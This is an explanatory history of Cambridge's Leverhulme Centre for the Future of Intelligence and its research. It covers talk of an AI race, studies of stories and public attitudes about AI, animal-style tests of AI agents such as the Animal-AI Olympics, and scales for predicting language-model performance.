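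David Runciman, a political theorist, asked whether democracies could manage a long transition to advanced AI when politicians think mainly about the next election. If they could not, experts might have to make more of the decisions, and voters might lose confidence in their institutions. He also asked who would be accountable when machines did more of the work of government, and whether corporations, as artificial agents that already make decisions, could help answer this. He returned to the comparison in *The Handover: How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs* (2023; RCW Literary Agency, *David Runciman*). The book came out three years after his role at CFI ended, so it is at most a late result of the project.

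Alexandrova and John, the philosophers of science who led the science and value project, started from the view that scientists' values affect what they study and how. *Science of Intelligence and its Values*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), says that such values can serve justice and wellbeing, but can also be hidden in theories and lend the authority of science to oppression. The project applied this view to the study of intelligence, in people as well as machines. The archive lists the project under two names and does not date the wording, but the project was on the list at the launch. CFI therefore had a place for critical research on the idea of intelligence from the beginning.

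Weller's project dealt most directly with systems already in use. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency*, one of the project's three strands aimed to make the internal workings of AI systems understandable. A neural network learns its task from examples, and nobody writes down the steps by which it reaches an answer. A doctor or judge who relies on one may therefore not know why it gave a particular answer or when it is likely to fail. This also makes it harder to check whether a very capable machine has the right goals, although the project concentrated on real-world use.

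### Talk of an AI race

In March 2017, before any of these projects had ended, Harry Armstrong interviewed Cave for *AI: what's the worst that could happen?* (2017). Cave thought a public backlash against AI, like the one against genetically modified food, was at least as big a risk as the technology itself, because people would lose its benefits. He also worried people would become dependent on machines and lose their skills, as doctors might if they typed in symptoms and read out the answer. He did not dismiss the possibility of disaster, but he did not lie awake worrying about robots with machine guns, and his priorities were clearly different from Bostrom's.

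Later that year Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was still running CSER, combined their interests in a paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race to develop AI was dangerous in itself, as was any actual race, because either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict between countries more likely.

This could happen through expectations, for example. Suppose two companies would each like to spend another six months testing a system, and each might wait if it trusted the other to do the same. If politicians and journalists keep telling them they are in a race, each will expect the other to release early and will have a reason to go first. The talk can therefore help start a race that neither company wanted.

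Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed to companies competing for a limited number of talented researchers, and to countries such as China announcing that they meant to lead the world in AI. In a later talk, *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quoted the remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" and a Chinese plan to build a "first-mover advantage". These quotations are good evidence that governments were talking about a race, but much weaker evidence that developers had already neglected safety because of it.

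In the same talk he divided the supposed race into many competitions, including for talent, business uses, emerging markets and military applications. A country might be ahead in one and behind in another, so asking who is winning can be misleading. He accepted that some competition is useful because it drives innovation. The 2018 paper discussed other ways of talking about AI that might encourage cooperation, and how researchers could promote them, but it likewise did not call for an end to competition.

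The paper jointly won a best paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. The Partnership on AI, whose members include leading AI companies, sponsored the prize, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Best Paper Award*. But the warning had little effect on public debate. Talk of an arms race between the United States and China became more prominent over the next few years, as McInerney (2024) noted in *Yellow Techno-Peril*. The paper is hard to classify as either risk research or the humanities, since its subject was how language affects the chance of a disaster. Cave was developing CFI's research on stories about AI at the same time.

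### From projects to programmes

CFI later grouped its research into a smaller number of programmes, probably around the spring of 2020, when Runciman, Alexandrova and John all finished as project leaders. The centre had planned its first projects for three years, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected research posts to begin about six months after the launch, so the projects were probably due to end at about that time. If so, CFI let them finish as planned and then chose what to do next. The change may have been gradual, since Snyder-Beattie's role had ended in 2019.

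Trust and transparency became part of a programme called AI: Trust and Society, directed by Weller. The Centre's *AI: Trust and society* describes the programme's purpose as examining the effects of AI "on society today". The programme also included projects on explaining medical AI, on religious communities' views of AI, and on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Another project reviewed research on the ethics of algorithms and proposed a plan for future work. Price was part of the programme, so the decision theory project may have continued some of his earlier work on agents who predict their own choices.

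The long-term work went mainly into AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme with CSER under Ó hÉigeartaigh. It covers foresight, risk and governance, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sean O hEigeartaigh*, so it was the natural successor to the projects on horizon-scanning and on policy and responsible innovation. Research on kinds of intelligence also continued, the only one of the six projects on Business Insider's list that was not moved to the archive.

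Value alignment had no direct successor at CFI. Researchers in the new risk programme studied the long-term effects of AI and how to govern it, but the mathematical work on goals and off switches had always been done at Oxford and Berkeley. Autonomous weapons did not get a programme either. The new Trust and Society programme aimed to protect democracy, but none of its listed projects addressed Runciman's question about whether elected governments could manage a long transition. Runciman later created a Centre for the Future of Democracy elsewhere in Cambridge, where he works on democracy for children and young people, according to the University of Cambridge. Science and value also ended without an obvious replacement, although Alexandrova and her colleague Rune Nyrup were connected with Weller's programme.

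The regrouping also separated present-day questions from long-term ones more sharply. Price and Vold had studied the future of work and the goals of self-improving machines in a single project. After the regrouping, Weller's programme covered the effects of today's systems, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's covered the long-term effects of AI.

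## Research on stories about AI, from 2017

When Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about an AI race, they assumed that the way people talk about a technology affects what happens to it. In 2017 Cave began to study this more generally, starting with stories about intelligent machines. The AI Narratives team held its first workshop on 16 May 2017, about seven months after CFI opened. The Leverhulme Trust's founding grant paid for Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon to work on the project, although it was not one of the six on the centre's website at the launch. Dihal had written a doctorate on how people explain quantum physics to adults and children, and Dillon was a literary scholar at Cambridge.

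CFI's partner in the project was the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. In 2016 and 2017 the Society had brought AI researchers and members of the public together to discuss machine learning, and questions from those discussions led to the project. CFI's interest in fiction therefore came partly from scientists who wanted to know why people react to AI as they do.

### How stories might affect technology

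According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives*, people imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build them, so their associations with the real machines are out of proportion to what the machines can do. The project's main report, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, makes this argument most fully. Most people know little about how AI works, so they judge it by the products they have used and the stories they have heard. The best-known stories are about humanoid robots and tend to end in paradise or disaster.

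These stories might influence what gets built, because someone who loved science fiction as a teenager may choose a career in AI, and excitement about one field can draw research money away from others. They might also influence what people fear. A patient who distrusts intelligent machines may turn down a better diagnosis, and a voter may worry about armed robots but not about the program that sorts loan applications. Politicians respond to the stories that sway voters, or believe those stories too. They may then fail to regulate a harmful industry because they expect great things from it, or spend years on rules for machines that nobody is building.

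Dillon suggested in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that stories can affect AI systems more directly, because the systems learn from text and other data that people produce.

If public reactions will shape AI over several decades, a centre for its long-term impacts has a reason to study them. The project therefore suited Gordon Marshall's description of CFI better than Ó hÉigeartaigh's. Ó hÉigeartaigh had put safety at the core, and research on robots in films helps with safety only if the stories change what engineers and governments do.

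### The workshops and the report

More than 150 people, including historians, film scholars, computer scientists, journalists and officials, came to the project's four workshops. Price, Russell and Shanahan, who were among the people most interested in very capable machines, spoke at the third, which was part of CFI's annual conference in July 2017. The report came out on 11 December 2018, according to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018).

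The team found that English-language stories usually give AI a human body. They do so because people take themselves as the model of an intelligent being and imagine machines doing human jobs, and because films need actors. Many of these AIs are exaggeratedly male and violent, like the Terminator, or female and conventionally beautiful, like Ava in the film *Ex Machina*. The robots in stock photographs tend to look white, a point that Cave and Dihal later developed in "The Whiteness of AI". Real AI often has no body. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) gave the examples of systems that help doctors detect breast cancer or help emergency services respond to floods.

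The same stories keep coming back partly because studios prefer films that resemble earlier successes and journalists in a hurry reuse familiar pictures. Plots also need something to go wrong, so a perfect world makes a dull story.

For the second workshop, the team invited people who had been involved in debates about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who ran the American atomic energy agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and people still cited this as an inflated claim decades later. With modified crops, worries about food safety mixed with anger at large corporations and the legacy of colonialism. But some participants thought fear had helped the nuclear industry by encouraging engineers to build safety into their work. Frightening stories about AI might have the same benefit, so the team could not simply recommend more cheerful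 ones.

They did not think anyone could control public stories or should try to. They recommended that people who write and speak about AI be open about uncertainty, draw on a wider range of authors and characters, and make room for public discussion.

### Four hopes and four fears

In 2019 Cave and Dihal published a classification of these stories in the article "Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality". They drew it from English-language Western portrayals of AI. It has four hopes, each with a fear that grows out of the same wish:

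- **Immortality and inhumanity:** AI keeps people alive and healthy for much longer, but they become more machine than human.
- **Ease and obsolescence:** machines take over the drudgery, and then people's jobs.
- **Gratification and alienation:** AI entertains people and keeps them company so well that they lose interest in one another.
- **Dominance and uprising:** AI gives a country powerful weapons, which turn on their owners.

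The hopes build on each other. People first want to stay alive, then to have free time, then to enjoy it, and finally to protect what they have.

Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, had already explained how a hope for AI turns into a corresponding fear. Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films, is a good example. A country that wants a perfect defence needs a system that can judge a situation and act on its own, because one that only follows fixed instructions will fail as soon as an enemy does something new. But a system that can choose its actions can also disobey, and Skynet becomes self-aware and turns on humanity. Cave and Dihal thought people wanted machines "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". This conflict is at least as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots destroy their makers.

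Russell's worry about badly chosen goals does not involve disobedience, so someone who learned about AI risk only from stories of rebellion could miss it. But stories can also explain this worry, as Russell's comparison with King Midas showed.

### What the British public thought

Cave and Dihal then worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC to find out how many people knew and believed these stories. Their paper, *Scary Robots*, reported an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Of these, 85% said they had heard of AI. Of the 622 people who described it in their own words, 42% gave a plausible answer and 25% mentioned robots. About 8% expressed anxiety without being asked how they felt, some with a single word such as "creepy".

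The respondents then read a sentence about each hope and fear, in random order. They rated how they felt about each one from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely they thought it was on a similar scale. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

| Hope or fear | What AI might do, in brief | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
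|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Let people live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Make people more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | Become preferable to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
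| Dominance | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Of the four hopes, only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Cave and colleagues took the reaction to the other two, the perfect friend and dominance, as a sign that people could see the fear behind them. That makes sense for the perfect friend, since nothing in the sentence describing it sounds bad. For dominance, they also considered the simpler explanation that people may dislike powerful weapons whoever owns them.

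They also argued that the pairs were real because about as many people had heard of each hope as of the fear paired with it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 53% who had heard of ease and the 55% who had heard of obsolescence might be largely different people.

The survey's wording also caused problems. Cave and colleagues admitted that the obsolescence sentence mentioned relationships as well as work, so it overlapped with the alienation sentence. The uprising sentence did not mention an uprising, and someone could think that computers would become more powerful than people without expecting them to rebel. The survey therefore does not show that 30% of the public expected a robot revolt.

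Cave and colleagues considered four of the ideas extreme. Judging by the scores they gave, these were immortality, inhumanity, gratification and alienation. The four did not include the idea closest to CFI's founding concern, computers becoming more powerful than people. Cave and colleagues also noted that experts disagreed widely about what AI could do, so whether a view is extreme depends on which expert one asks.

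About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies or politicians for not listening, one asked who would listen to an 80-year-old, and others thought nobody could stop the technology.

### Stories from other regions

The first project covered only the English-speaking West, mainly Britain. From 2018 to 2022 Dihal led a second project, Global AI Narratives, with support from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind as well as the Leverhulme Trust. In 2018 she looked for partners at a meeting of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. She complained on one slide that the team was really tired of seeing pictures of the Terminator.

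The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives* describes a plan for ten workshops outside Britain and North America, and the team eventually ran eleven. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore hosted one on 7 September 2018, and Waseda University in Tokyo hosted another five days later. *A Shared Fate* (Kong, Harjani and Lim, 2019) reports that CFI and CSER also ran a workshop on AI and existential risk in Singapore that week, with the government's Centre for Strategic Futures. At this stage, research on stories was clearly growing alongside research on risk, without replacing it.

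Later workshops included one in Cairo in October 2019 and three online with South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council, where Rachel Adams, now CFI's executive director, worked at the time. According to the council, the researcher Chenai Chair argued at one of the African workshops that AI policy will repeat existing injustices unless it takes account of women's circumstances.

The best-known finding is that Japanese stories more often show robots as friends and less often show them taking jobs or rebelling. The Royal Society contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a blue robot cat. *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* (Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues, 2021) linked the difference to a philosophical tradition that stresses the connections between humans, animals and machines.

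Their own subject was the Middle East and North Africa. They argued against the idea of the region as a "technology desert", partly by citing medieval Baghdad, where three brothers wrote a book on how to build nearly a hundred automata. They also discussed *Al Nihaya*, an Egyptian television series set in 2120, after the United States has broken up and Arab states have won a war for Jerusalem. Robots in the region's stories are often female servants, much as they are in Western ones. At the Cairo workshop, the only explicit question about Islam and AI was whether driverless cars could comply with Islamic law. The speakers were much more concerned that AI would make inequality worse.

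These findings come from a one-day workshop and a review of other research, so they may not represent the whole region, where the Arab League alone has 22 member countries. They are good evidence of which stories and worries the region's specialists consider important, but the public might have given different answers.

CFI's researchers collected much of this work in two books. *AI narratives* (2020), edited by Cave, Dihal and Dillon, includes historical studies that begin with Homer's golden servants and cover medieval legends and Renaissance stories of artificial slaves. *Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Cave and Dihal, has 25 chapters arranged by region. Their subjects include evil and funny robots in Soviet science fiction, Indigenous AI, recent Chinese fiction and intelligent machines in Singapore. Some chapters are hardly about stories in the usual sense, such as So Young Kim's on South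 Korean government policy and Abeba Birhane's on the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa. By this time the research on stories had begun to merge with research on power and colonial history.

### Do the stories change anything?

Some government documents on AI mention fiction, but this does not show that a story changed a decision, because an official may add a famous film to a document after settling the policy on other grounds. Dihal pointed out that a 100-page US Navy report had referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he invented as a plot device and which have to fail for there to be a story. She and her colleagues also noted that France's national AI strategy refers to English-language science fiction.

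Dihal and colleagues also cited a 2018 House of Lords report as recognising the influence of stories. The committee thought many hopes and fears about AI were unrealistic. But CFI had sent the committee written evidence in December 2017, as the University of Cambridge noted, so the committee's agreement may not be independent support.

Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard studied what AI researchers read, and the Royal Society team took this qualitative work to indicate that science fiction had a significant influence. But people who loved science fiction might have gone into computing anyway. In 2018 the team said that stories had real effects, but that researchers still had to gather much of the evidence. It wanted a large survey to measure the effects on careers, research topics and ethical views, along with case studies of particular scientists.

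The history of other technologies is inconclusive because the influence of stories is hard to separate from that of events. Views of nuclear technology, for example, could come from Hiroshima and Chernobyl as well as from films. The Royal Society team acknowledged this difficulty, and also that the case studies reflected participants' own experiences.

Dihal and colleagues wrote that *The Terminator* and *I, Robot* had shaped how people see AI, and that such visions had affected its use across the world. In the British survey, only 14 people mentioned fiction when they described AI. Two of them named *The Terminator* and one named *I, Robot*. Nobody had asked them about films, so the small numbers do not disprove the claim, but they give it little support. Poorer and less educated respondents were also less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than people (39%, against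 47% of the others). This does not fit a simple theory of media influence, and it surprised Cave and colleagues because tabloid newspapers often illustrate articles on AI with the Terminator.

Technology also influences stories. Cave and Dihal connected the murderous computer HAL with the space race, and Skynet with the rise of the internet. If writers and the public are both reacting to new machines, they may have the same fears without influencing each other.

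To separate these possibilities, researchers could randomly assign people to read an article about either killer robots or medical software, then ask them a month later what governments should regulate. Cave and colleagues recommended research on whether less extreme stories would reduce people's anxiety. Such studies would test the effect of stories on opinion, but researchers would still have to trace particular decisions by engineers and ministers to find any effect on those. Stories that people have heard since childhood probably have some influence on them, but the project mostly assumed that the influence was large and did little to measure it.

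### Treating risk as a story

Research like this could make existential risk too easy to dismiss. If a scholar explains the fear of superintelligent machines as the latest version of an ancient myth, readers may conclude that the danger is imaginary. Similarly, *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from outside CFI, describes the fear that an armed, autonomous AI could wipe out humanity as an overestimate, and expectations of AI as "fundamentally shaped by fiction".

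The Royal Society team sometimes took a similar view. They warned that talk of "implausible AI" could distract people from present problems, and thought human-like AI might be decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. Whether a fear is false depends on what AI will be able to do, so the value of their warning depended on how accurate their forecast was.

But an idea can have mythical origins and still be true, as Cave himself pointed out in *AI vs IQ*, his review of a book of essays on the singularity. This is the idea that machines will soon become so intelligent that history enters an unrecognisable phase. Cave wrote that he used to be a sceptic, largely because of the almost religious awe around the subject. Yet people dreamed of flying for thousands of years, and now they can. He had come to think there was good reason to take the argument for an intelligence explosion seriously,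 although he accepted that one could do so and still reject its premises or conclusion.

So Cave did not think that risk was only a story. Dillon's view was also compatible with research on risk, since she called science fiction a vast collection of thought experiments about what might happen. But the team encouraged journalists and other communicators to find alternatives to the humanoid robot and to connect AI with everyday life, and a journalist who did both would probably write less about extinction.

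### From stories to justice

CFI put both projects into a programme called AI: Narratives and Justice, with Dillon as its director. An early CFI description lists them as the programme's only active projects, with three more in development, on the history of AI, gender and decolonising AI. The programme therefore began with research on stories and later expanded to include work on justice.

Both narrative projects have ended, and the page for the Royal Society's *AI narratives* is now an archive. Dihal became a lecturer at Imperial College London, according to the Centre's *New book*, and is now a visitor and associate fellow at the Centre. Neither project seems to have led to a major new study in 2025 or 2026, though Oxford University Press published a paperback of Dihal and Cave's *Imagining AI* on 28 August 2025.

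The interest in other cultures has outlasted the projects. CFI and the University of Bonn started a conference series called Many Worlds of AI, to be held every two years. Speakers at the first conference discussed Buddhist and Indigenous approaches to technology, but also generative AI and the law on facial recognition, according to its online proceedings.

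## Kinds of intelligence, from animal minds to tests of AI systems

The research on kinds of intelligence continued after the regrouping and is now one of the Centre's five programmes, which Henry Shevlin and John Burden direct. The programme does not fit easily under either risk or the humanities. Psychologists, philosophers of science and computer scientists have done most of the work, and their best-known results are test scores.

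The programme started from the idea that human intelligence is one kind among many. A program can beat every human at Go and still fail to do what a chick manages a few days after hatching, which is to keep track of something that has gone out of sight. It makes little sense to put the chick and the program on a single ladder with humans at the top. (Cave was separately studying the history of the concept of intelligence, including how people had used it to rank one another.)

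According to the Centre's *Kinds of intelligence*, the ultimate aim is to map the possible intelligences, whether biological, artificial or hybrid. One project, the Atlas of Intelligences, collects research on subjects ranging from bacteria to bee colonies. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, another project, on creativity, extends Halina's work and tries to compare animals and machines without using human creativity as the standard.

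### Why test machines like animals

Comparative psychologists study animals that cannot explain what they are thinking, so they have had to learn to infer it from behaviour. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes their rules for designing tasks. A task should need only the skill under study and basic skills and motivations the animal already has, such as moving around and wanting food. The experimenter should also remove every other way of succeeding.

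For example, researchers may test a rat's spatial memory by hiding food at the end of each arm of an eight-armed maze. If the rat keeps returning to arms it has already emptied, it probably does not remember where it has been. But a rat that can smell the food can avoid the empty arms without remembering them, so the researchers have to control for smell first.

AI researchers, by contrast, usually trained a program on a game and then tested it on the same game or a slight variation, so a program might score well only because the test was familiar. Researchers from CFI's groups at Cambridge and Imperial, with the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo in Valencia, therefore built a virtual laboratory called Animal-AI, in which a program takes the place of the animal.

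The laboratory is a square arena 40 units across, and the agent is a ball one unit wide. It sees the arena through a single camera as a grid of coloured pixels, and it senses its own speed. At each step it can move forwards, backwards or not at all, and turn left, right or not at all. Experimenters put walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes in the arena, along with balls that stand for food. Green and yellow balls give a reward, and red ones a punishment. The agent also loses a little reward at every step, for a total of 1 if it uses all its time.

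The developers first showed how much familiarity can matter by training one agent on 2×2 mazes and another in arenas with more and more randomly placed walls, then testing both on four types of maze.

| Test | Agent trained on 2×2 mazes | Agent trained on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 maze | 99% | 64% |
| 3×3 maze | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled maze | 55% | 53% |
| Circular maze | 41% | 39% |

The first agent's success rate fell by more than half when the mazes changed shape, though someone who saw only its first score would think it had learned to solve mazes. The second agent's score fell less but never overtook the first agent's, so the experiment is better evidence against the usual way of testing than for a better way of training.

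### Finding food that has gone out of sight

Psychologists call the ability to keep track of hidden things object permanence. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes one test of it from a later version of the laboratory. The agent starts frozen, facing a blue wall. A green ball drops behind the wall and disappears, and then the agent can move.

The camera image now contains no green, so an agent that has only learned to head for green pixels has no target. To succeed, an agent has to keep some record of where the food went, go round the wall and touch the ball before time runs out. If the food is worth 2 and the limit is 500 steps, an agent that reaches the food in 150 steps scores 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, while one that never reaches it scores −1. The experimenter sets a pass mark between these two scores.

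Similar tests on chicks sometimes use two barriers, one too small to hide the object. A chick that searches behind the larger one seems to know that the object still exists and where it could be.

### The 2019 competition

In 2019 the team ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition for which 60 teams spent four months training agents. Crosby and Beyret joked in their announcement that AI had made great progress on the hard problems and it was time to tackle the easy ones. *Challenge Accepted* (McGill, Beyret and Halina, 2019) gives the aim as comparing animals and AI directly, so the competitors, like the animals, did not know the exact tasks in advance. They could build their own practice arenas, and they learned only how many tests their agent had passed.

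There were 300 tasks, each in three versions. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) compared the entries with a very simple program they wrote by hand, which moves towards food-coloured pixels and away from red ones. The averages in the table include only the entries that beat this program overall.

| Category | Tests | Simple program | Best entry | Average |
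|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory tasks | 162 | 56.7% | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| Choosing an arm of a Y-shaped maze | 69 | 72.5% | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| Going round a barrier | 45 | 0.0% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| Mazes with several arms | 54 | 7.4% | 51.9% | 30.5% |
| Working out where food must be | 27 | 0.0% | 25.9% | 14.3% |
| Waiting for a larger reward | 30 | 32.1% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| Gravity and support | 27 | 40.7% | 44.4% | 30.6% |
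| Hidden food | 90 | 0.0% | 25.6% | 8.0% |
| Choosing the larger amount | 90 | 41.1% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Using objects as tools | 126 | 0.8% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Changed colours and surprises | 90 | 26.7% | 54.4% | 35.0% |
| Finding the way when the lights go out | 90 | 28.9% | 57.8% | 40.5% |

Most teams used reinforcement learning. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, repeatedly watched for his agent's mistakes and adjusted its training to correct them. For example, he gave it a small reward for moving upwards so that it would look for ramps. But the best agents were reliable only on the introductory tasks and the simpler mazes. On the hidden-food tests, the ten best teams averaged 9%, according to the Animal-AI Olympics website. People scored close to 100% on the original 300 tests, and some animal species had passed most of them. Nematode worms could solve some of the easiest tests, but only animals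 such as crows and chimpanzees had solved the hardest.

The competition was also a success for the partnership CFI had planned in 2015. Crosby, Beyret and Shanahan were at the Imperial spoke, and Halina and the psychologist Lucy Cheke were at Cambridge. They acknowledged the Leverhulme Trust's grant.

The team wanted to compare animals, people and AI more closely afterwards. In the later version, children can play as a hedgehog, a panda or a pig. Voudouris and colleagues cite several studies that compare learning agents with human players, and one that tests language models that can process images. They still thought the more complex experiments were too difficult for the best systems. Others have also built on the laboratory. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), supported by McGill University, replaces the rolling ball with an agent that must control its own limbs.

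### Whether animal tests suit machines

The main objection to giving machines animal tests is that a machine may fail for reasons that would never apply to the animal. On the gravity tests, for example, the average entry did worse than the simple program. An experimenter can safely assume that a crow recognises food, but when Crosby and colleagues watched the agents, they found that many did not recognise it in the top half of their view, probably because they had practised mostly with food on the ground. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of whether they could predict where a falling object would land.

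A pass can also be misleading, since an agent that always looks behind walls would find a lot of hidden food without remembering anything. Beyret and colleagues admitted that, because each team designed its own training, nobody could say whether a better score came from a better learning method or from better training.

They responded by using many tests, starting with very easy ones. If an agent can go round a wall and can recognise food in every part of its view, but fails when the food rolls behind the wall, then trouble with moving around or recognising food is a less likely explanation. Changing the colours or the layout also makes it harder to pass by following a fixed habit. Running many tests is much easier with software than with animals, since researchers can reset an agent and rerun it as often as they like. The laboratory now has over 12,000 tests of object permanence alone.

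This answers much of the objection, but Beyret and colleagues called it only a partial solution. Psychologists still disagree about how animals and infants keep track of hidden things, so they cannot tell AI researchers exactly what to look for in a machine. The reply also depends on testers thinking of the right easy tests, and the team noticed that some agents ignored food above them only after getting a surprising result.

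### Rating what a question demands

The same problem arose with language models. A model may solve a university mathematics problem but get simple arithmetic wrong, and its average score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, does not help predict which questions it will get right. From 2021 to 2023 the centre worked on better measurement in a project called RECOG-AI, with funding from DARPA, an American defence research agency.

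Some of the same researchers, including Burden, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, had already found a way to infer an agent's visual and navigational abilities from its test results. But experts had to model each ability and annotate every test, which would be far too slow for thousands of questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), again including those three, used the language model GPT-4o for the annotation.

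GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover types of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3, and a tenth as many could at each further level. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic.

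Five people checked GPT-4o's ratings by rating 900 cases themselves and discussing their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement. All five had co-written the paper, so people who had not helped to develop the scales might agree with GPT-4o less.

The ratings showed that some benchmarks do not test what their makers intended. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also depends a good deal on several other abilities, so a model could do badly on it without being bad at logic.

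A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. To measure each ability separately, Zhou and colleagues used only questions on which no other demand was higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 on natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest ones would have lowered that percentage to below 40% but left its ability score at 4.3.

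Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models in this way, of which OpenAI's o1 was the strongest. Larger models had more knowledge. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The result on understanding other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

### Predicting success on new questions

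The simplest way to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly is to compare its abilities with the question's demands. For each scale, let *a* be the ability and *d* the demand. Zhou and colleagues turn the difference into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

This is 0.5 when the ability exactly matches the demand. They then combine the 18 results with *g*, the chance of guessing the answer:

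*S* = ((*p*₁^0.25 + *p*₂^0.25 + … + *p*₁₈^0.25 + *g*^0.25) / 19)^4

The powers give low values more weight than an ordinary average would, because strength in one ability often cannot make up for weakness in another. Zhou and colleagues also tried an ordinary average and a geometric mean, but the version with powers best separated right answers from wrong ones.

They illustrate the general idea with a model with only four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. If the question also has four possible answers, *g* is 0.25.

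| Scale | Ability | Demand | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

Combining five numbers instead of 19 gives an *S* of 0.49, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary average. The second ability is clearly the problem, and *S* would rise to 0.62 if the developer raised that ability from 2 to 4.

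The full formula can give a high score to a model that will probably fail, a weakness that isn't visible in the small example. If a model exceeds 17 of the 18 demands by three levels but falls two levels short on the last, it will probably fail a question that really needs that last ability. *S* is still 0.82, because the 17 surpluses outweigh the one shortfall. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking questions by difficulty for a particular model than for estimating its actual chance of success.

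To better predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program on each model's past results, using the 18 ratings and the chance of guessing correctly. They compared it with a language model they had trained to make the same predictions from the question's text, and with a program that used a numerical summary of the question's words. Each score below is the chance that a program ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5.

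| Prediction from | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings and the language model worked about equally well on familiar tasks, but the ratings worked better on new material. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training with the ratings took four seconds for each model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the language model.

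Two other results make the method look less impressive. The small program still scored 0.742 on familiar tasks when it used only a question's length, how unusual it is and how easy it is to guess, so much of its success there did not depend on measuring mental abilities. The advantage on new benchmarks also almost disappeared for o1 (0.710 against 0.704). Zhou and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 had answered 84% of the set correctly. They proposed extending the scales to 10 for stronger models, and the models of 2026 do need harder questions.

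Other researchers have already used 16 of the scales, in *Scales++* (2025), to choose smaller sets of test questions, which makes testing cheaper. The study by Zhou and colleagues came out in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* credits the University of Cambridge with leading the study, while Microsoft's *ADeLe* presents it as the work of Microsoft researchers with Princeton and Valencia. CFI was the first institution listed on the 2025 version, and seven authors gave it as an affiliation, so the centre has a strong claim to a share of the credit.

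### Machine consciousness

The programme also includes a project on the nature and function of consciousness in humans, animals and AI. The centre links this project to how people should treat animals, the welfare of patients in a persistent vegetative state, and moral status. The project's description lists questions rather than results, and this research has been much less prominent than the work on testing.

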